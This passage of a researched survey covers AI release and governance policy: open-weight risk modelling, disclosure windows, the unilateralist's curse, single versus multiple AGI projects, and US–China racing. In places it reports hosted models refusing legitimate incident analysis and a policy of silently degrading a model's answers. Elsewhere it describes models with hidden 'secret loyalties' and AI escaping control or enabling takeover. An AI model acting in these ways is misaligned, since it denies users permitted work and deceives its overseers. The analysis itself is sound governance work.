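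Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its probability of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. Immediate release gives everyone access at once, which raises each group's probability of having access at year t by e^(−λt).

| Time since the decision | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Release adds for adversaries | Release adds for defenders |
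|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 62 points | 70 points |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 39 points | 50 points |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 6 points | 12 points |

At every date, release adds more access for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries would have found a substitute sooner. But access may not be equally useful to both. The baseline sets the usefulness of the released model at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. When access is multiplied by these figures, release adds more capability for adversaries during the first seven months. After a year, it adds 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries, a smaller difference than in access alone.

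Opportunistic misusers have almost no substitutes, so they receive nearly the full gain. Suppose the model gives them one unit of capability, a unit does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as good in a defender's, and nothing else counts. Release then does more harm than good after a year if opportunists cause even a twentieth as much harm per unit. Commey's full model also includes other benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and a bonus for defenders when many of them take part.

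All of these rates are illustrative. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the result reverses. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 3.7 times as much for the adversary as for the defender after a year. Measured gaps between open and closed models aren't enough to determine the rates, because a comparable model may exist for months before a particular group can get and use it.

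The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. This assumption fails when a foreign developer releases comparable weights, because everyone can download them on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, adversaries and defenders wait about equally long, so withholding a model gives adversaries little advantage, though it also achieves little once the comparable weights are released.

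### Marginal risk as a method

Commey's calculation is one way to estimate marginal risk. As Commey reports, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for measuring an open model's risk against that of its substitutes. It also argues that both the benefits and the harms of open models arise because users can customise the models and developers can hardly monitor their use.

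Commey refines this by asking the question separately for each group. A reviewer would name the groups that a release affects, list how each might get a substitute, and estimate how much capability the release adds for each by a stated date. The reviewer would then judge how easily each group can turn capability into harm or protection. An average over all users could hide the fact that a release adds nothing for spies but a great deal for petty criminals.

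The estimated risk of a release depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two developers plan to release equally capable models on the same day. Each can say that its release adds no risk because the other model will be available anyway, yet the two releases together may add a lot. If each compares its model only with what was available the day before, both find a large risk, but neither learns whether holding back alone would help. A company deciding alone should take its rival's plans as given, whereas a regulator that can restrain both should compare releasing both models with releasing neither.

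### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Commey builds on two factors from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). The substitution rates cover only the first, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. The second is whether defenders can absorb the knowledge and put a fix in place.

Fixing a flaw takes work even after it is found. In software, a defender has to check a patch, distribute it and get people to install it. An attacker has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden, but may need only one weak point. An AI that speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities helps both, and which side benefits more depends on who completes the remaining steps sooner. In some fields there may be no affordable fix. Bostrom imagines a future where anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism while protection against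 it remains prohibitively expensive. Giving defenders the same knowledge would then help little, and the risk would grow with the number of people able to make the organism.

Commey gives open release a defensive advantage because it lets many more people take part. Different maintainers know different programs, languages and organisations, so a hundred of them can protect systems that a hundred copies of one security team would miss. In the baseline, defensive reach is 0.18 under controlled access and 1.00 with open weights. The results depend heavily on this difference, but nobody has measured it, and new users add protection only if they do defensive work.

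Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Commey, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. They finished analysing the more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. The incident shows that a defender with an account may still lack useful access, and that a model need not be the most capable one available to be useful to defenders, though a single case cannot show how often such refusals happen.

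People cannot always run a model they are free to download. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for its Kimi K3. Commey's formal model can include a delay between downloading weights and using them effectively. With that delay, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders early access only if defenders can use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

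### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can give selected defenders early access before releasing the weights to everyone. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of such early access. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), which Commey cites as a precedent, derived the best delay between finding a software flaw and announcing it, so that the vendor has time to patch it.

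The window protects anyone only if defenders deploy their protection before two other events: adversaries finding a substitute and the public release. Commey assumes that defenders finish deploying at a constant rate μ. The probability that they finish in time during a window of τ years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first factor is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either of them finishes before it does. In the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average. Commey also gives an unfavourable case in which μ is 0.5 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year.

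| Length of the window | Deployed in time, baseline | Deployed in time, slow defenders and fast adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No public release | 72% | 11% |

Lengthening the window soon stops helping. In the unfavourable case, even a permanent window fails eight times out of nine, and only faster deployment or slower adversaries would make success more likely. A developer could therefore release the model publicly once patches are complete instead of on a set date, and pay for help where deployment is slow.

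These probabilities are optimistic in that they leave out leaks from the selected defenders and patches that don't work. A larger group of defenders protects more systems, but the model could also leak from more places. Defenders may also get early access and never use it to fix their systems, and outsiders can't tell whether they did unless someone records when the fixes went in.

### Which release policy comes out best

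Commey compares four policies: controlled access through the developer's servers, an early window for defenders followed by public release, immediate release of weights with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Commey scores each policy's welfare as the value of its benefits minus its harm, with later years counting for less. Releasing weights also incurs a one-time deduction because nobody can recall them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip out any safeguards. In the baseline, safeguards still deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the defenders' benefit by 13 percent.

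With the baseline values, the early window scores −1.07, safeguarded weights −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but the model caps it at two, and Commey warns against treating the length as a recommendation. The difference between the top two policies is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

Each policy is best under some conditions. When opportunistic misuse is very low, safeguards mostly hinder defenders, so the least restricted release is best. Safeguarded weights are best at moderate levels of misuse, and the early window at higher levels. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. If a state adversary already has an equivalent model, withholding does not weaken it, and the case for control rests on preventing other misuse and rare but lasting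 losses.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded weights were best in 44 percent of them, the early window in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimally restricted weights in 7 percent. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations with a narrower range of input values and in 32 percent with a wider range, where safeguarded weights were best in 33 percent.

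The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access won in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38 percent when it was in the highest. The speed at which adversaries could substitute another model made less difference, with controlled access winning in 25 percent of combinations in the slowest quarter and 13 percent in the fastest. The harm casual users would do therefore matters at least as much as whether foreign governments can get a similar model, although the public argument tends to be about the governments. The assumed benefits of openness also matter, since controlled access won in 31.5 percent of combinations when they were smallest and 6.5 percent when they were largest.

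A company's ranking may differ from the one that is best for society. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and user data whether or not it improves security. Open release can draw developers to a company's products or undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse. Commey also starts with a finished model, so the scores leave out the possibility that releasing weights speeds up the developer's rivals, an effect on which Bostrom and Gan disagree.

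### When any one of many can release

If several organisations have comparable models, the one most favourable to release decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this produces too many releases even if everybody wants only what is best for the world. Each actor estimates the value of releasing, with some random error. If release would in fact be harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

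1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With two actors it is about 10 percent. If the same ten actors face three harmful releases in turn, the chance that at least one release happens rises to 79 percent.

The unilateralist's curse is strongest when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. Suppose the actors' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of release is −1, each actor has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, and with four actors the chance that at least one releases the model is about 50 percent. If the true value is −3, the chance is only 1.3 percent even with ten actors. An obviously disastrous release is therefore unlikely to happen by honest mistake, but experts disagree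 widely about what would happen if an advanced AI model were misused, and this makes the errors large.

The 40 percent figure also assumes that the actors err independently, which is doubtful for AI developers. They read much of the same research and may use similar tests, so a flaw in one popular test could mislead them all. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance of at least one wrongful release would be 5 percent. If they shared a judgement half of the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 23 percent. The average number of wrongful releases is the same in each case, but shared errors cluster them. Since nobody can recall the weights after the first release, ten releases at once may do little more harm than one. If so, independent errors are more dangerous, because they make at least one release more likely.

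Other departures from the simple model raise the risk. If one of the ten developers has a 30 percent chance of error instead of 5, the chance of a release rises to 56 percent. A developer that expects a competitor to release a similar model soon may also see little marginal risk in going first, and if all ten reason this way, each becomes more likely to release. At first only a few developers can release a model of the highest capability, but their number grows as others catch up, so withholding becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

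Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. One method is to vote and respect the result. If ten actors err independently 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least six wrongly favour release is about three in a million. But if their errors always coincide, the chance is 5 percent, so correlated errors make voting less effective as well as weakening the curse. An actor that cannot consult the others can instead require a higher expected benefit before it acts. In one example, where true values vary as much as the errors do, four actors should each release only if they estimate the value to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

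The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. If a worthwhile agreement to slow down needs the consent of ten developers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the agreement has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

The strength of the case for holding back is disputed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether history supports their principle. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped to correct the balance. In AI, a company that sells hosted access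 already has a reason to withhold its weights, and adding more caution could make it withhold too much. The curse instead adds to the existing pressure to release when a company hopes to undercut a competitor by giving its model away.

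## Arguments for and against a single project

A formal model can change the number of developers and hold everything else fixed, but a real merger would also change how rival states respond, how easy the weights are to steal, and how much power the people in charge have. People arguing for or against a single project try to weigh all these effects without equations, so their conclusions depend on premises that a reader can accept or reject separately. The project usually proposed is American. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

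### Racing at home and racing with China

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson distinguish the race among Western developers from the race between the United States and China. Merging the Western developers would end the first race, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. How much safety this adds depends on what the developers would have done otherwise. Competition gives them some reasons to be careful, because rivals look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. A government could also restrain several developers through regulation, but there is little American evidence for this so far. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development was an executive order, which the government had overturned by 2025.

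Merging American developers into a single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooled computing power could lengthen it, unless China merged its own developers too. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A longer lead also helps only if the project uses the extra time for safety work. A government that merged its developers to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even if it were far enough ahead to do so.

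A longer lead can also leave less time overall to prepare. Suppose a merger brings the American arrival date forward by six months, and China's response brings its date forward by four. The American lead grows by two months, but safety researchers and legislators everywhere have at least four months less to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson expect China's response to cancel most of the benefit, but say they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete.

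### Whether one project is easier to protect

A single project would have fewer security systems that can fail, and it could probably draw on the government's best protection. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so one enormous project might be as exposed as several smaller ones. It would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and minor states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

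Several companies can be more vulnerable to theft than a single project, even if each is harder to steal from. In a hypothetical case, thieves have a 50 percent chance of success against the single project. If they divide their efforts among three companies, their chance against each might fall to 33 percent, but their chance of stealing from at least one would be 70 percent. The three companies would be safer than the single project only if the chance against each were below about 21 percent.

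This calculation treats the three companies' models as equally valuable, but a thief gains less from a company well behind the leader. It also compares the two arrangements on the same date, but if the merged project reaches a dangerous level of capability a year sooner, it has a year less to build its defences. The case for several companies still depends on a government that will impose strong security on all of them. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason why the American government couldn't do this, but they say they are not security experts.

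### Each project as another chance of disaster

Another argument for fewer projects does not depend on racing or theft. Each independent attempt to build a very advanced AI has some chance of producing one that its developers cannot control, and a single such AI may be enough for a catastrophe. If that chance is 5 percent per project, the formula for repeated chances in the previous section gives a 14 percent chance of at least one uncontrollable AI with three projects and 23 percent with five. If racing raises each project's chance from 5 to 8 percent, the figure for three projects rises to 22 percent.

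Supporters of this argument assume that a controllable AI could not protect people from an uncontrollable one that another project finished a few months later. They point out that people are fragile and easy to threaten, and that destroying is often easier than protecting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly argues that a disease engineered as a weapon can spread by itself long before anyone has a cure.

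Opponents reply that one success could also help everyone. A responsible developer might find a reliable way to control advanced AI and share it, or produce experimental evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, which would persuade other developers and governments to be more careful. Suppose each project has an independent 40 percent chance of learning to control its AI. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent, and the chance that all five succeed is 1 percent. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success is enough, but much worse if a single failure is fatal.

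Whether the arguments for or against a single project are stronger may change as AI advances. While AI can't yet do irreparable harm, failures are survivable, so developers can learn from them and a good safety method has time to spread. This becomes less true once an AI can design weapons that could kill most people. At any stage, a company with a reliable safety method might not share it, because doing so would give its competitors something of great commercial value.

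The argument also treats the risks as fully independent, although, as with mistaken releases, developers use similar methods and could all overlook the same flaw. It further assumes that fewer projects will make fewer attempts, but a single project that trains five generations of models takes as many chances as five projects that train one each. The argument therefore supports a single project only if that project examines each model thoroughly and is willing to wait before training the next.

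By licensing each large training run, a regulator could make several developers proceed as slowly as a single project could. Some defenders of the argument would call this centralisation too. Several organisations would still own advanced models, which affects how concentrated power is much more than how many risks developers take.

### Comparison, criticism and secrecy

If there is only one project, outsiders have nothing to compare it with. With several developers, a regulator can respond to one developer's discovery of a dangerous fault by asking the others whether they have checked for it, and a researcher who thinks an employer is ignoring a problem can move to a competitor. In a single project, a leader's mistaken belief could shape every model, and the people best qualified to notice the mistake would all work for that leader.

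Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that this requires researchers outside the leading companies. As an example of the risks of closed control, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The criticism worked because outsiders could use the product and find out about the policy. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier, so is not a neutral judge of closed companies.

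Errors are easiest to correct when people can see them and survive them. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that nobody can safely run repeated large-scale tests of an AI that is rapidly improving itself. Outside critics could still find weaknesses in a plan for such an AI before anyone carried it out, but they couldn't learn from a series of accidents the way the aviation industry did.

A single project would probably also be more secretive than today's companies, since protecting its weights from foreign spies would be one of its main purposes. That secrecy might give the project more time for safety work, as it did for developer A in the earlier example. But a small group would decide whether the evidence of danger was serious, and nobody outside could check its reasoning. Only that group would know how powerful the AI had become, so courts, legislators and the public could not respond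 in time if the group abused it.

This objection applies to secrecy about capabilities and risks, not to protecting weights. A project could keep its weights secure and still publish its test results or let independent experts inspect its work. In practice, the two kinds of secrecy are hard to separate completely, because a rival may learn from detailed test results what is possible and roughly how to achieve it.

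### How a few people could stop needing everyone else

Anyone who seizes power today needs many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policy and workers have to keep the economy running, so even a dictator can fall if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI might do much of this work. A few people who controlled it could then take or keep power without the cooperation of many others.

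This argument has three premises. AI must be capable enough to replace the people whose refusal to cooperate would matter. It must obey the small group rather than the law or the public. And nobody else can have AI of similar strength or discover the plan in time to stop it. Having a single project mainly affects the third premise. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project could more easily keep its best models to itself, because it would have no competitors to match. They also think it could more easily build in a "secret loyalty", where a model appears to serve everyone but acts for one person or group when it matters. If there were several developers, each could use its own experts and AI to check the others' models for such loyalties.

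Government involvement would add to the problem. The United States has one president and a limited number of senior officials, so its government can work more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain the state's resources, and the state would lose an independent source of expertise that might have challenged it.

The leaders of a single project could abuse their power even if they began with good intentions. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, leave or retaliate. Someone who no longer depends on anybody escapes those pressures, and a project with so much power would also attract people who want power. Even if its leaders always behaved well, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

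Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. This would require AI that rapidly improves itself until the project is far ahead of everyone else. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop others from developing comparable AI. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government starts with more military power and can take it over. The note's conclusions are tentative, and the scenario is less likely if progress is slow or competitors soon catch up.

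A common objection is that people can abuse an AI's power only if they control the AI. Anyone who thinks that loss of control is much more likely will therefore care less about which people run the project. But the two dangers can occur together. Someone who uses AI to overthrow a government has to give the AI weapons and access to essential services, and weaken the people who might otherwise restrain it. If the AI turned out to have aims of its own, it would already have the means to pursue them.

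Having several developers doesn't guarantee protection either. Three companies could collude, and if one is far enough ahead, the others may not be able to detect or resist what it does. But more people could defect from a conspiracy among three companies than from one within a single company.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a merger and call its overall effect very unclear. They think China's response and sensible regulation of several developers would make the safety benefit small. They also think no published plan contains checks strong enough to bind a project once it has enormous power.

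They also list what would change their minds. They could be overestimating the government's ability to regulate or protect several companies, or somebody might design reliable checks on a single project. They doubt that the risk of AI takeover is high enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but they have not modelled this. The repeated-chances argument bears most on this last point. If one failure is fatal and each project has a substantial chance of failing, a few extra projects could add more danger than they remove.

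In their view, the difference between a good and a bad single project is larger than the difference between one project and several. The conditions that would make a single project go well may also be likely to make several go well, since a government competent enough to supervise one project well could probably regulate five. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly concludes that careless centralisation could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

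Some people favour planning for a single project because they think one is inevitable. Training is becoming so expensive that few companies can afford it, and the American government is likely to become heavily involved. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also work with several companies through contracts, as it already does in defence.

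### The Manhattan Trap

The case for a national project often rests on the claim that the United States must build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, before China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two main premises of this case: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive and understand what is at stake. It argues that these premises make racing self-defeating. If the advantage would not be decisive, coming second is tolerable, and if states do not think and act this way, a rival may not be racing at all.

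The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived too suddenly for other states to keep pace and made nuclear retaliation ineffective. A Chinese government that expected both would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might judge a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres less dangerous than waiting. The United States could avoid this risk only if one of three things were true. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no reason to race. It might not notice the project, but this is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or it might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have none of the spare time for safety that a lead was supposed to provide.

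The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a government that feels threatened will attack, since attacking a nuclear power also endangers the attacker's survival. A frightened government could try to bargain or steal the weights instead. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that Chinese policy is hard to predict. They also observe that the American project would advance Chinese AI if China can steal the weights, and that China has more reason to use force if it can't.

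If the first premise is true, loss of control is also more dangerous. An AI that can overpower armies would be catastrophic if it escaped, and a sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop new methods of control. The people who controlled such an AI would also have the same military advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries, and could use it to end democracy in their own country, even if the project was meant to defend democracy against China.

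Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even a far from perfect inspection system could provide enough assurance.

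That threshold depends on what a country expects from racing alone. If a lone racer gets 9 instead of 2, a country needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the other will hold back. If it gets 12, no amount of confidence is enough, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. A government that believed superintelligence would bring military dominance, but dismissed the risk of losing control of it, would put the value of racing alone very high. The argument therefore depends on governments understanding the dangers as well as the advantage.

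Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much confidence could be required. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with survival would build. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 percent. But if the American project also brought a separate 15 percent chance of war, its total risk would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer even without an agreement.

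Inspection is difficult because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable, since a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary uses of AI and no part of the economy would yet depend on it. But companies also train commercial general-purpose models in very large data centres, so an inspector might struggle to tell one from an early stage of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also say that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

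### Designs that share or limit the power

Several designs are meant to keep the safety benefits of fewer independent projects without giving one group unchecked power, but each still leaves someone with an important power.

| Design | Power that remains | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| One training project that licenses its models to many companies | Deciding how to train the models, and using them first | The project's managers and the government above them |
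| A multinational project | A possible decisive advantage over non-members | The member governments with the most votes |
| A treaty that limits training | Deciding when the limit ends | The body that sets the conditions, and any state whose consent is necessary |
| Mutual deterrence | Disabling another country's project | States capable of sabotage or attack |

In the strictest version of the licensing design, which Hadshar and Davidson suggest as one possibility, the single project could do only pre-training and safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with the companies that adapt and sell them. Western developers would no longer race to do larger training runs, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. But the project would use the newest models before anyone else, including for AI research. A hidden loyalty that it built in during pre-training might survive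 in every company's product. And if the government let the project stop sharing, the companies would have no models of their own.

A related proposal would keep several developers but limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. This would reduce the danger of one developer pulling far ahead, but powerful weights could then be stolen from more places.

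A multinational project spreads authority among governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership of American allies and private companies, because a company has little legitimacy to make decisions for humanity and a national project could undermine its own country's democracy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours a coalition of democracies, if the first project might become a world government. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country's voting weight would be fixed, so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with members renegotiating it after a set number of years.

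The coalition would make takeover by one leader less likely, but it would weaken outside checks. It could include every country needed to make advanced chips, so non-members would be less able to threaten it or demand access. Forethought therefore proposes giving non-members large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Those promises would be hard to make credible, because a coalition with overwhelming power could break them or make its temporary rules permanent.

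The third design is a treaty to limit development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, and examines how the agreement might end. The cap would slow progress without stopping it, since developers could still improve their algorithms and data. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation writes the conditions for raising the cap, subject to the members' approval. If the members can't agree, they may extend the cap by two years or end it. A state that wants to resume development may therefore be able to do so by refusing every condition.

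Members could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to construct, and members would need time to respond if an outside country began to catch up. In Finke's main scenario, the chief penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Under another proposal, members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. This would make enforcement much stronger, but any member with a key could halt everybody else's work.

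The treaty might also lead back to a single project. Finke describes an earlier proposal that would end the limits only after the members had created a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Such a project could become more powerful than any one member. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It also rejects a single national project, which rivals could see from space and attack. Its alternative, "mutual assured AI malfunction", uses that vulnerability as a deterrent. A state that tries to monopolise superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable its project, first by spying and secretly corrupting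 the training, then by open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and as a last resort by striking the data centres. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, so the paper expects projects to remain vulnerable.

Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks, but treat the threat as a reason for states to agree not to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat itself as a deterrent, and proposes inspections so that states don't mistake an ordinary commercial service for a bid for dominance. It does not propose that the standoff last for decades.

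*Against racing to AGI* regards deterrence as promising but sees several problems. Deterrence would probably slow progress without halting it, and an act of sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become much less stable. Deterrence also gives a say in the future of AI only to states that can carry out such attacks. Most countries would have no influence over when those states used that power or what they demanded in return for restraint.

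## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Formal models assume that developers work out what is best for them and act on it. Researchers can check this assumption by putting people or language models in a simplified race and recording what they choose.

### A race for two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The two played rival companies in a race, and in every round both chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development.

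A Safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. If both players choose Safe, each earns 1 point for the round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. Whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

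Choosing Unsafe always earns a player more within a round. Its only drawback is the risk of a setback at the end of the race, in which the player loses everything. Only players who win or tie face this risk. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In this invented race, the maximum risk is 60 percent:

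| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna's steps so far | Ben's steps so far | Anna's points so far | Ben's points so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

If the race ends now, Anna wins by half a step. She chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so her risk of a setback is 36 percent. She has a 64 percent chance of keeping 108.4 points, an average of about 69, while Ben is certain to keep his 6.6. If Anna had chosen Safe in the last round, she would have tied, with a 24 percent risk and an average of about 43 points. The extra risk was worth taking, although both players would have had 55 points with no risk if they had chosen Safe throughout.

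Over a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe get about 61 on average if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. People in the two riskier groups therefore had a shared interest in staying Safe. But a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that one choice carries less than a 7 percent chance of a setback.

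### What people chose

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices, and measured it by asking each person to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

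Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. People who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after people did not behave as predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so people may respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the group played later than the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age and sex.

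The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people imitated their rivals. The odds that a person chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, meaning that chance would produce an effect at least this large about one time in twenty if position made no difference. The effect was not significant when the analysis left out people's first-round choices. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

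These findings are exploratory because the researchers did not commit to testing them in advance. Anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance, so the effect of falling behind should carry little weight until a new experiment confirms it. The statistical evidence for imitation is much stronger, but it doesn't establish a cause, because nobody assigned the rivals' moves at random. If a pair drifted into risky play for some other reason, each person's choices would still predict the other's. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the estimated effect on people who had just chosen Safe fell by more than half and narrowly missed significance. That adjustment may go too far, since imitation can itself make a pair riskier.

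In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers react to each other, while in Gan's, each picks one pace for the whole race. If people do imitate their rivals, Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect. One reckless developer could then make others reckless, and a cautious one might make others more cautious.

The stakes were far smaller than a real developer's. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and people received another £2 for taking part. A setback took away the winner's earnings but not the rival's, so participants bore all the harm from their own risks. In Gan's model, developers race partly because each counts only its own share of the harm it causes. The experiment leaves out that reason for racing, so it may understate the problem. But a developer who expected to die in a catastrophe might be more careful than someone risking £2.

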